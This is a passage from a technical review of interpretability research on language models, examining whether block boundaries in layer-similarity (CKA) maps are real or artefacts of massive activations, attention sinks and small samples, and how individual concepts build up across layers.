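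They then reduced this large map to one number per layer, using a method that neuroscientists use to describe the human cortex. For each site, they kept the highest 10% of its CKA scores and measured how similar these were to the scores kept for every other site. They used these similarities to calculate a coordinate for each site, so that sites with similar patterns of CKA scores have similar coordinates. A layer's position is the average coordinate of its 11 sites. Plotting these positions against depth gives a continuous profile with no built-in division into blocks.

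Lee and colleagues used the profiles to compare six base models with versions trained for reasoning. The overall shapes were similar. In each pair, the largest differences were in one run of neighbouring layers covering 15 to 35% of the model. These runs show where further training changed a layer's relations to the rest of the model, so they aren't blocks of similar layers. The average difference inside a run was only 1.29 to 2.69 times the average outside it, so the runs don't have sharp edges.

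The rule selected the longest run of layers in which the smoothed difference was at least 70% of its peak. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, this would have selected 15 of the 32 layers. Lee and colleagues considered that too many for their later experiments, so they raised the threshold to 85%, which left eight, layers 15 to 22. The choice of text mattered even more. With the mathematics problems they used for this selection, the run was at a relative depth of about 47 to 72%. It was at layers 7 to 12 with Wikipedia passages and layers 1 to 5 with random words, so the three runs did not overlap.

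None of the teams reports using a clustering algorithm to divide the layers:

| Study | What CKA compared | Main grouping | How the team set the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Last token of each passage, at layer outputs | Blocks, interpreted as part of four stages | Judgement, using several kinds of evidence |
| Fu and colleagues | Activations before the residual connection | Three phases | Visible pattern in the map, with no stated cut-off |
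| Goel and colleagues | 32 averaged token positions | Two large middle blocks in Qwen, one in Llama | Peaks in a transition score |
| Gong and colleagues | Directions of vocabulary tokens | A stable middle band | Several diagnostics, fixed before testing |
| Lee and colleagues | All tokens, at 11 sites per layer | A run of layers changed by reasoning training | Threshold at 70 or 85% of the peak |

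Despite these differences, the studies of single models mostly agree that the first few layers differ from the middle layers, but they agree much less about boundaries within the middle layers.

### How sharp are the edges?

An edge that is easy to see on a map can be a modest drop in CKA. Lad, Fu, Goel and their colleagues don't list the scores on either side of an edge, but the colour scales on their maps limit what those scores could be. Lad and colleagues use a different scale for each model, starting near 0 for the smallest GPT-2 and for Pythia 1.4B, at about 0.5 for Llama 3.2 1B, and at about 0.6 for GPT-2 large.

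A fall in CKA from 0.98 to 0.90 covers a fifth of the colour range on the map of GPT-2 large, but only 8% on the map of the smallest GPT-2. The scale for GPT-2 large also suggests that no two of its layers score much below 0.6. If so, no single step in the model changes the arrangement of texts by more than about 53 degrees, well below the 81-degree step in the 12-layer masked diffusion model. The edges on the GPT-2 large map could still be sudden relative to the model's other steps, but testing that would require the CKA between every pair of adjacent layers.

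Fu and colleagues plot CKA between adjacent layers and report that it changes most at the boundaries between their phases. They describe these changes as peaks, but similarity should dip at a boundary, so it isn't clear what the plot measures.

Their effective-rank figures for GPT-2 are easier to interpret. With the model's 12 layers numbered from 0, the effective rank falls from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3. It then climbs to 756 by layer 11, with no single step contributing more than a fifth of the rise. Compression therefore starts abruptly but ends gradually, so any boundary between the compression and specialisation phases falls within a gradual change. The size of the initial fall is uncertain, because the effective rank at layer 3 ranges from 64 to 507 depending on how strong a direction must be to count.

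Lad and colleagues found evidence of an abrupt change near the middle of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL by swapping neighbouring layers. They moved a layer one place earlier and compared what it added to the residual stream with what the original layer would have added there. In the first half of the model, the two outputs overlap noticeably, which is consistent with neighbouring layers refining the same features. About halfway through, the similarity drops sharply. Csordás and colleagues found a change in how updates behave at a similar depth in Llama 3.1 70B.

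The trends are smoother in GPT-2 XL, which has twice as many layers as Pythia 1.4B. Lad and colleagues suggest that extra layers could let a model change its predictions more gradually, though they also mention differences in training. This experiment and the one by Csordás and colleagues both measure what layers add to the residual stream, so the change they found may not produce an edge in a CKA map.

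### Deleting and swapping layers

If the layers in a block do similar work, deleting one or changing their order should do little harm. Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and found this largely true of the middle layers. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same trend.

The models were more sensitive to changes in their first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer made every model's predictions uncertain, and in some models swapping the last two layers had a similar effect. Belrose and colleagues also found that only the first layer was crucial, since removing any other hardly reduced how well the model predicted text. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because it turns raw token vectors into the form that the rest of the model uses.

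These results support a large middle block with different layers at the ends. They don't support a boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, because deleting layers on either side of it does little harm. The tests are also not fully independent of CKA, since removing a layer that makes only a small update will tend to leave both the arrangement of texts and the final prediction almost unchanged.

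### Similar geometry, but not idle layers

The layers in a block have similar geometry, which might suggest that most of them are unnecessary. The strongest evidence for this comes from *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues. They used the similarity between layers to choose a run of layers to remove, then trained the shortened model briefly to repair the damage. Some models lost up to half their layers before their scores on common question-answering tests fell much.

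But the extra training may have let the remaining layers take over some of what the removed layers did, and question answering is only one kind of task. Other experiments show that similar layers still contribute. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a group of five twice, which would have changed nothing if the layers were idle. When the group was in the later half of the model, the predictions became consistently more confident.

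Lee and colleagues found that layers in similarly organised models can differ in what they contribute. They took the run of layers that reasoning training had changed most and copied it into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, without further training. This raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, averaged over six models. Copying runs of the same length that didn't overlap with the selected one lowered accuracy on average. Choosing the layers whose raw CKA scores had changed most worked less well than the original selection in all 18 combinations of model and problem set.

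Block boundaries have not been especially useful for choosing layers within a single model either. Goel and colleagues tested them in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. The small model receives activations from a few of the large model's layers, and its drafts are better if those layers provide different information. Usually, the layers are one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

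For Qwen3-4B, Goel and colleagues first chose three layers by entropy, which measures how evenly variance is spread over the directions of activation space. With these layers, the large model accepted 0.085 more tokens per pass than with the usual ones, averaged over four test settings. When the researchers also used CKA transitions to narrow the choice, the gain was only about 0.04. For Llama-3.1-8B, both methods did slightly worse than the usual layers, and the version with CKA did worst. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to Llama's broad block of similar layers, which makes it matter less which layers the small model receives.

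A block doesn't show which concepts its layers represent, even if it is a real feature of the model rather than a product of a few extreme activations. For example, Fu and colleagues label two layers of GPT-2 "semantic core", but they took that label from earlier research and didn't test whether those layers represent meaning.

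## Which boundaries in a CKA map are artefacts?

A boundary in a CKA map is misleading if most of the texts keep their arrangement across it. A few extreme examples can create such a boundary, as can the massive activations that language models produce on certain tokens. Using too few examples tends to hide boundaries instead, because it raises low CKA scores.

### One vector against ninety-nine

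Suppose a layer represents 100 examples by 100 vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. At the next layer, one vector grows to length 100 and the other 99 don't change. CKA between the two layers is 0.10. In the first layer's Gram matrix, the long vector's inner product with itself was one of 100 equal nonzero entries. In the second it is 10,000, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it makes up almost the whole matrix. If the vector grows only to length 10, CKA is 0.20, and if it grows only to length 3, CKA is 0.81.

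While the long vector persists, CKA between later layers stays near 1. It would stay above 0.999 even if the other 99 vectors turned in new directions, as long as they kept their length and remained at right angles to the long one. When the long vector shrinks back, CKA drops again. The map then shows a block with a sudden transition at each end, even though the other 99 vectors may have stayed the same at both transitions and changed a great deal between them.

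Nguyen and colleagues traced the blocks in image classifiers' CKA maps to a small number of test images. They ranked the images by their position along the first principal component of a layer inside a block. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one training run these dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. Removing the most extreme 10% of images eliminated the block in all three runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The blocks reflected a strong learned response to certain backgrounds, but gave little information about how the networks arranged the other images.

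Rescaling every vector to length 1 would bring CKA back to 1 in the example with 100 vectors. Ignoring length helped less in the image networks, where a cosine kernel gave weaker blocks than linear CKA but was still sensitive to the dominant images. Those images also pointed in similar directions, and if a tenth of the sample shares a direction, those vectors form a large cluster even at normal length. The study used a debiased estimator of CKA, so debiasing doesn't solve this problem either.

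*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that extreme changes to only 2% of the points can reduce CKA to nearly zero. It compares a set of representations with a copy in which 2% of the points have been perturbed. CKA fell as the perturbation grew, on both synthetic and real data. Ordinal measures, which use the order of the distances between points rather than their size, were robust to the same change.

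### Massive activations

In language models, the likely counterpart of a dominant image is a token with massive activations. These activations usually appear abruptly. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), they first appear at layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, and a single layer produces them in each model. In LLaMA2-7B they stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32 and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge in one layer, and that their direction is stable afterwards.

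The first token usually carries them, and it is often a special marker that opens every text. It also tends to be an attention sink, a token with little meaning that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the first token's vector in six models, using about 7,500 mathematics problems. The length grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually somewhere in layers 0 to 5. In Pythia 410M it rose at layer 5 whatever the input.

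At the same point, a measure called matrix-based entropy fell. This entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the squared size of a text's token vectors. Its dip in the middle layers is known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long first token must cause one:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Here σ₁² is the squared size along the strongest direction, M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other tokens lie along the first token's line. The bound holds because the first token's direction captures all of M and a fraction α of R, and the strongest direction must capture at least as much.

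Suppose a text has 512 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. One direction then holds at least 95% of the total squared size, even if α is zero. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, that share rises to 99.95%.

The researchers then stopped the MLP in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B from adding its output to the first token. The token's vector length stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens', the attention sink disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some models, including Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing just one stage only partly reduced the compression. In a CKA map that included the first token, such a model might have several boundaries with the same cause.

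These results suggest that the compression valley mainly reflects one token. The alignment term αR was small beside M throughout the compressed layers, so a dip in entropy doesn't show that the representations of the other tokens had become simpler. However, removing the attention sink doesn't fully separate that token's effect from changes in the other tokens, because it also changes what they receive.

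Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless build a broader account, called mix-compress-refine, on these transitions. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. Massive activations then appear, and from about 20 to 85% of the depth the sinks limit further mixing while the representation is compressed. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors grow towards the first token's length, and attention becomes more local. The compressed phase starts abruptly but ends less abruptly, because the other vectors begin to grow at 40 to 60% of the depth. In this account, massive activations control how much information tokens exchange. If that is right, their appearance is a real sudden transition in how the model works, but not necessarily in how it arranges concepts.

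### When would the first token affect CKA?

Those experiments measured entropy, attention and vector length, so any effect on CKA is an inference. It depends on which vectors the researcher compares.

If the sample contains all the tokens from many texts, the first tokens are a small group of extreme points. In a GPT-type model, the first token can't receive information from later ones, so a marker that opens every text has the same vector in all of them. With texts of 512 tokens and a marker vector 100 times as long as the others, this repeated point would account for about 95% of the variance after centring. About two in three random samples of 200 tokens would contain no first token, so repeating the analysis with a new sample could give a different map.

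If the researcher averages the token vectors of each text, the marker contributes less to the average of a longer text. A marker vector with norm 1,000 adds a component of norm 10 to the average of a 100-token text, but only 5 to that of a 200-token text. Centring doesn't remove this difference, so if the other vectors have norm 1, the averaged representations would vary mainly with text length.

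Comparing only the first tokens causes another problem. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) treats a layer as worth training when the CKA between its input and output is low. For RoBERTa, it compared only the classification marker at the start of each text. Before the first layer, that marker is identical in every text, so centring turns its matrix into zeros, and the score was near zero. This made the first layer look extremely important, but leaving it out of the training changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

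Other tokens can keep changing inside a block created by the first token. *OrthoRank* (2025) followed individual tokens through Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Once the attention sink had formed, the first token's direction hardly changed, while the other tokens drifted steadily and ended up pointing in quite different directions. If the first token dominated the sample, linear CKA would show these layers as a uniform block even though most tokens were drifting.

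Massive activations may explain part of an early map of the Pythia models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports three groups of similar layers: the first three, the final one and everything in between. Massive activations that appear after a few layers and fade at the end would produce the same pattern. But Lad and colleagues found blocks in Pythia 2.8B using only the last token of each passage, which excludes the first token. The 2023 study also found that the middle layers of the 6.9B model were similar to those of the 1B and 1.4B models, but not to those of the 2.8B model. If the same first token dominated all four models, all three comparisons should have shown high similarity.

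### A test with the largest coordinates removed

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *LastOPD*. They were training a small model to imitate the internal activations of a larger one and wanted to know which layers corresponded. Using tokens from 200 texts, they computed linear CKA between every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and every layer of Qwen3-4B. Pairs of middle layers had an average CKA of 0.98, and the value varied little between pairs. Yet the two models differed widely in ability, solving 24% and 83% of a set of mathematics problems respectively.

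Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude, 20 of 2,048 in the smaller model and 25 of 2,560 in the larger. This brought the most similar layers closer to the same relative depth in the two models, so a few coordinates had strongly influenced the original map. The correspondence was still poor in places. No layer of the smaller model had its best match among layers 16 to 26 of the larger one, and the similarity between the two models' last layers was only 0.38.

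In that original map, layers 1 to 15 of the smaller model were all most similar to layer 6 of the larger one. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that first-token sinks appear at layer 6 in Qwen3-4B, so the first token may be responsible for this pattern.

The test compared two models, so it doesn't show whether boundaries within one model's map would disappear. It also removed coordinates rather than tokens, and an average over all tokens can't distinguish a coordinate that is fairly large on every token from one that is enormous on a few. The nearest evidence from a single model is the break at layer 4 of Pythia 12B, which disappeared when Belrose and colleagues excluded two coordinates, though they used a different measure from CKA.

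### A CKA of 0.038 between neighbouring layers

One of the lowest published scores for neighbouring layers may be a case of this kind. Cheng (2026), in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*, computed linear CKA across the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 8,192 problems. For each problem, Cheng divided the answer into eight consecutive parts, averaged the activations in each part and joined the eight averages into one long vector. The scores were:

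| Layers compared | CKA | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 17 | 0.038 | 88° |
| 16 and 24 | 0.124 | 83° |
| 16 and 32 | 0.543 | 57° |
| 24 and 32 | 0.842 | 33° |

Between layers 16 and 17, the Gram matrix turns by nearly 90 degrees, the maximum possible. Yet layer 16 is much more similar to layer 32 than to layer 17. A lasting reorganisation of the answers would probably not reverse like this, but a few dominant points that appear after layer 16 and lose influence by layer 32 would produce this pattern.

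Wong and colleagues found a candidate in the same model, which they call secondary sinks. These are tokens away from the start of the text, often line breaks, spaces or digits, that suddenly turn into attention sinks in the middle layers. Their vectors take on the direction of the first token's vector and become at least ten times as long as average. Some sinks last for 2 layers and others for 22. In 500 long reasoning texts, Wong and colleagues detected 623 secondary sinks in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, all of which arose at layer 16. Cheng numbers the layers from 1. If Wong and colleagues number them from 0, their layer 16 is Cheng's layer 17, and the sinks appear at the same step where CKA collapses.

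Averaging wouldn't necessarily hide such tokens. Solutions in another of Cheng's tests had about 170 tokens each, so an eighth of one would have about 21. If one token's vector were 100 times as long as the others, it would shift the average of that part by nearly five times the normal length. The main doubt is how often this happens. Wong and colleagues found slightly more than one secondary sink per text, in texts that could run to thousands of tokens, so most of Cheng's shorter answers may contain none. But a small minority of extreme answers would be enough to dominate linear CKA.

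The same cause could explain why Goel and colleagues found two large middle blocks in Qwen3-4B but one in Llama-3.1-8B. Wong and colleagues detected secondary sinks at layer 16 in the Qwen model and none in the Llama model. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the boundary between the Qwen blocks lies at layer 16 and whether it remains when the sink tokens are removed.

Cheng used the drop only to help choose layers 16, 24 and 32 as the basis for another model. Using all three instead of layer 32 alone raised that model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 11% to 28%, but this doesn't test whether the boundary was real, because Cheng didn't compare them with three layers chosen in another way. A better check would rescale each token's vector before averaging, or leave out the longest vectors, and then recompute the score between layers 16 and 17. If it stayed near 0.04,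 the case for a sudden reorganisation of the answers would be much stronger.

Even sinks do not form entirely suddenly. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Wong and colleagues found that future sinks had normal vector lengths until layer 22, but by layer 19 they formed a cluster separate from similar tokens that would not become sinks. Replacing their activations in earlier layers often prevented the sinks from forming. The change built up over several layers before one MLP made it visible to any measure that depends on vector length.

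### Too few examples

With few examples and many activations, the standard CKA score is high even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For n examples and two unrelated layers of width p, it reduces to about

CKA ≈ p ÷ (p + n)

With 4,096 activations, unrelated layers would score 0.97 on 144 prompts, 0.45 on 5,000 and 0.04 on 100,000.

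The two layers look alike only because of the diagonals of their Gram matrices, which hold each example's inner product with itself. If a layer's p activations are random with variance 1, each diagonal entry is about p, while the other entries are positive or negative with a typical size of √p. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results, the n diagonal entries contribute about np², and the rest roughly cancel out. The product of the two matrices' norms includes both np² from the diagonals and about n²p from the other entries, so CKA is about np² ÷ (np² + n²p), which simplifies to p ÷ (p + n).

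Real activations are less evenly spread than this, so their effective dimension is smaller than the width and the inflation is usually milder. The inflation can also vary with depth, because it is smaller in layers where a few directions dominate than in layers where variance is widely spread. Differences in a CKA map based on a few hundred texts can therefore partly reflect how evenly variance is spread within each layer.

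Murphy and colleagues showed this in practice by comparing image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed the standard CKA scores. Debiased CKA gave zero for shuffled and random data. It gave a small positive similarity for brain scans of people looking at 720 images, and none for magnetic recordings from another experiment.

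The debiased estimator leaves out each example's comparison with itself. It starts from the uncentred Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero, giving K̃ and L̃. With **1** as a column of ones, it then computes

HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**′K̃**1**)(**1**′L̃**1**) ÷ ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**′K̃L̃**1**) ÷ (n − 2)] ÷ (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the remaining entries, and the other two account for centring without reintroducing the diagonal. CKA is the same ratio as before, with this version of HSIC used for all three values. This CKA can be slightly negative when two layers are unrelated.

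Debiasing corrects for a limited sample of texts but not for a limited sample of activations. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the debiased score is too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. If two identical systems each have an effective dimension of 300 and we record 200 different neurons from each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. The paper's estimator corrects for this by also leaving out each neuron's comparison with itself. This correction matters most in neuroscience, since researchers can record every activation of a language model with open weights. It would matter for language models if researchers kept only a random subset of activations to save memory.

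No correction can remove the bias entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator when neurons are sampled. They constructed a system in which each neuron has one response pattern with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Compared with a system that always has the first pattern, its true CKA is

p ÷ √(2p² − 2p + 1)

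The average of any estimator over random samples of N neurons is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true value isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimator can be unbiased across a whole range of p. The proof samples neurons rather than texts, but CKA is a ratio in either case, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues found that the bias left after their correction was small compared with the bias it removed.

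Xiong and colleagues study an alternative, the centred kernel distance. Its square, HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L), does have an unbiased estimator. But the distance depends on scale, which is a problem for comparing layers because the residual stream grows with depth. Two layers with the same arrangement of texts could be far apart. Dividing by each layer's estimated size would fix that but would bring back a ratio.

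### Controls for a CKA boundary

A boundary is more likely to reflect a change in most texts if it survives these checks:

- Leave the first token out of the comparison, along with any other token whose vector is far longer than the median. Keep the opening marker in the input, because the model may depend on it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that omitting it removed massive activations from Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models but also made their predictions worse.
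- Rescale each token's vector to length 1 before averaging or centring. A boundary that disappears came from differences in length.
- Use the debiased estimator, and report the number of examples and activations. Several thousand independent texts are better than many tokens from a few texts, because tokens in the same text are related.
- Shuffle the examples in one layer to see what score unrelated data would get. Separately, run the model on texts with their words in random order. If the boundary remains, it doesn't depend on the meaning of whole sentences.
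- Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. A boundary that appears there comes from the architecture. One that appears only after training could still come from massive activations, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues first saw in Pythia after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.
- Try an RBF kernel with several bandwidths, using more examples for the narrow ones. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, scores with a narrow bandwidth varied slightly more between samples than linear CKA did, even with three times as many images.
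- Draw a new sample of texts and, if possible, use a model trained from a different random seed. Nguyen and colleagues found different dominant images in different training runs, so a boundary in one model may not recur in another.

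## Do individual concepts build up gradually?

CKA reveals little about any one concept, so we have to track a concept separately to see whether it builds up gradually. Henry tracked seven concepts in 35 models and found that separation often peaks more than once across the layers. The first version of the study, from May 2026, also reported a phase transition between the peaks, but the second version, from August 2026, withdrew that claim.

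### From a curve to regions

The seven concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of similar texts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The 35 models come from eight families and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. At every layer, Henry recorded the residual stream at the last token and computed separation, the gap between the two groups relative to their spread.

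Two other measures go with it:

coherence(l) = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

velocity(l) = [separation(l + 1) − separation(l − 2)] ÷ 3

The λs are the variances along the principal components of all the texts at layer l, so coherence is the share of variance that the largest component explains. Coherence doesn't use the labels, so a high value could mean that the concept dominates the representation or that something unrelated does. Velocity is the average of three successive changes in separation, so it is positive while separation is rising.

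Separation and coherence can change independently across layers. For causation in the 32-layer model OPT-2.7B, separation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23, but coherence is highest at about 25% depth, where separation is low between its last two peaks.

The peaks divide the model into regions. A detection program looks for local peaks that stand out from their surroundings by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and places a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. If the dip between two peaks is shallower than 3% of the maximum, the program merges them. The first region starts at the first layer and the last one ends at the last layer, so every layer belongs to some region. Henry calls each region a Concept Allocation Zone and scores it by how prominent it is:

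score = (peak prominence ÷ mean separation) × (1 + coherence at the peak ÷ mean coherence) × √(layers in the region ÷ layers in the model)

Peak prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two valleys beside it. If that height is half the mean separation, coherence is average, and the region covers a quarter of the model, the score is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Concepts averaged 2.20 regions per model. The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, extends the analysis to 17 concepts in 29 models, where the average was almost the same, at 2.21. Of the 493 concept-model pairs, 113 had one region, 225 had two and 155 had three or more. So in more than three quarters of cases, separation rises, dips and rises again.

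Many of the dips may be unimportant. In GPT-2 XL, the program finds ten regions for the seven concepts. If a peak has to stand out by 10% of the maximum instead of 0.5%, only seven regions remain, one for each concept.

The regions also can't show whether a rise was gradual. In a 24-layer model where separation peaks at layer 12 and then declines, it could have climbed evenly from the first layer, or stayed near zero until layer 11 and reached the peak in a single step. Either way, the model would have one region covering all 24 layers. Henry describes concept formation as a process that extends over depth, but the region would extend over depth in both cases.

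### Seven concepts in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the concepts reach their highest separation at these depths:

| Concept | Peak layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 13 | 27% |
| Temporal order | 21 | 44% |
| Certainty | 23 | 48% |
| Moral valence | 23 | 48% |
| Sentiment | 24 | 50% |
| Causation | 25 | 52% |
| Credibility | 45 | 94% |

Negation has a second peak at layer 19, where it scores 0.41, compared with 0.44 at the first. Credibility has a weak peak at layer 9 (0.17) and a strong one at layer 45 (0.84). At layer 45 its separation reaches 1.17, the highest of the seven concepts. The separation of one concept can therefore still be increasing long after another has passed its peak.

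These positions are less certain than they look. In version 1, credibility peaked at layer 29, but the dataset contained about 200 pairs per concept, not the stated 250. When Henry rebuilt it, the peak moved by 16 layers, a third of the model's depth, and the average number of regions fell from 3.4 to 2.20. When a curve has two peaks of similar height, a modest change in the texts can change which one is higher.

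Peaks also move when the texts come from a different source. In four models, Henry compared the original pairs with about 1,400 pairs per concept written by 14 language models. The median shift was 9.4% of the depth, which would be four or five layers in GPT-2 XL.

### The withdrawn phase transition

When a concept has two peaks, its directions at the shallow and deep peaks differ. Version 2 reports cosines of 0.12 to 0.41 between them (angles of 83 to 66 degrees) across 34 combinations of concept and model. Version 1 had found a similar range and concluded that the model switches from one encoding of the concept to another at the valley between the peaks. Henry called the change "abrupt, not gradual" and interpreted it as a phase transition.

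But the cosine between a concept's directions at two distant layers doesn't show whether the direction changed gradually or suddenly. Suppose the peaks are 15 layers apart and the cosine is 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. A steady rotation of about 5 degrees per layer would produce this, with a cosine of 0.996 between neighbouring layers, but so would a single 73-degree change at the valley between the peaks.

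A later check in the same research programme found that the layers where separation dips coincide with the layers where the direction turns sharply no more often than in shuffled data. Version 2 therefore withdraws the claim of a phase transition and leaves open whether the two peaks reflect distinct encodings or one direction that rotates gradually.

However, the failed check isn't evidence that directions rotate gradually, because a direction could still turn abruptly at layers unrelated to the valleys.

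### How quickly the direction turns

*Geometric Evolution Maps* measures the turn at each layer directly:

turn(l) = 1 − |u(l) · u(l − 1)|

Here u(l) is the concept direction at layer l, scaled to length 1. A turn of 0 means the direction stayed the same, and a turn of 1 means it rotated by 90 degrees.

The directions in the first and last layers of a region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of this difference. In seven models, the study split the text pairs in half and estimated the direction at the same layer from each half, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

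The rotation seems uneven. The largest turn between neighbouring layers, measured for each concept in each model, averaged 0.38 (about 52 degrees). If a rotation of 73 degrees were spread evenly over ten steps, each turn would be only 0.008 (about 7 degrees).

This looks like evidence of abrupt change, but noise may account for part of it. The study measured the 0.97 at separation peaks, where the direction is easiest to estimate. At the start of a region the two groups usually differ less, so the estimated direction can change a lot even if the concept develops smoothly. One region also always starts at the first layer, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the embedding. A large change in direction at a middle layer where separation was already high would be more convincing.

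The direction doesn't become fixed at the end of a region either. In the 598 regions that end before the model's last layer, the direction at the region's last layer had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, a turn of about 34 degrees. The average across all 1,091 regions was higher, at 0.906, because the other 493 end at the model's last layer, where the study compared the final direction with itself and so got a cosine of 1.

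### Is there a layer at which a concept is finished?

If a concept's direction settled at the end of a region, the best place to read it would be just after that point. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tests this by removing the direction from the residual stream:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

where h is a text's activation vector. The study then measures how much separation remains at the model's final layer. The less that remains, the better the direction captured the concept. Removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, so the method does find a direction that matters for separation.

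The study compared removing the direction at the layer just past the end of each region with removing it at the region's peak. Removal past the end worked better in 341 of 493 cases (69%).

However, the layer past a region is almost always deeper than the peak. After a late removal, the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept, so late removal has an advantage whether or not the direction has settled. As a control, the study compared each layer past a region with another layer at nearly the same depth. Removal worked better at the original layer in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Depth therefore explains most of the earlier advantage, and the end of a region doesn't appear to mark the point where the concept is complete.

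An earlier control that seemed to show the opposite made an uneven comparison. It removed the direction at an average of 2.57 layers on one side and at a single, usually shallower, layer on the other. The layers past the region came out ahead in 361 of 382 comparisons.

Another experiment suggests that later peaks build partly on earlier ones. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the study removed a concept's direction only at the shallower regions and measured separation just past the deepest one. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by an average of 15 to 40% depending on the model. If each peak encoded the concept independently, removing the earlier encoding should have left the later one mostly intact.

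### How reliable is the regional account?

All these results come from one independent researcher, and none of the work cited here replicates them. Some of the texts are also flawed. Human raters judged 180 pairs from the 17-concept dataset and considered 66% of them clean. None of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, because the texts meant to be morally neutral were morally bad. A separation curve built from such pairs shows how the model separates morally good texts from bad ones, not texts with moral content from neutral ones.

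The tests of whether regions matter are also partly circular. Henry defines regions by the distance between two group averages, removes the direction that joins those averages, and then checks whether the distance has shrunk. The distance has to shrink at the layer where the direction is removed, so only a reduction that lasts until the final layer is informative. A small test of next-token predictions avoids this problem, and it found that removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer.

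Henry published seven predictions before running the analysis, and none was confirmed. Three failed, including the prediction that concepts form in a consistent order across models. The other four were untestable, inconclusive, based on too few concepts or outside the scope of the study.

One of those four, that abstract concepts need wider regions than concrete ones, concerns gradual build-up. In a larger test with 17 concepts and 45 models, the rank correlation between abstraction and width was 0.307. But the abstraction ranking was Henry's own. Width also depends on the number of peaks, because a concept's regions divide all the layers among them. A wide region may therefore mean only that the concept has few peaks.

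### Belief points

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where a concept grows fastest. They scored each text by its position along the concept direction. The "belief point" is the layer where the average score of texts that have the concept rises most from the previous layer.

They used 10,000 texts per concept. This matters for Gemma-2-2B, where *Geometric Evolution Maps* found that 250 pairs were too few for a stable estimate of the direction. The belief points, with the accuracy of a probe at the same layer, were:

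| Concept | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88% | 1 | 55% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 88% | 9 | 77% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80% | 15 | 63% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90% | 14 | 91% |

A belief point doesn't have to be a sudden transition, because any uneven curve has a steepest step, even if that step is barely larger than the next one. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has a belief point for truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe is only slightly better than guessing.

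The definition also favours later layers. Palit and colleagues required accuracy at the belief point to be close to the best of any layer, so a steep rise before the concept was fully readable wouldn't count. They also didn't divide the score by the spread within each group. A layer that makes all activation vectors longer can therefore raise the score without making the groups easier to tell apart, and vectors in the residual stream do get longer with depth.

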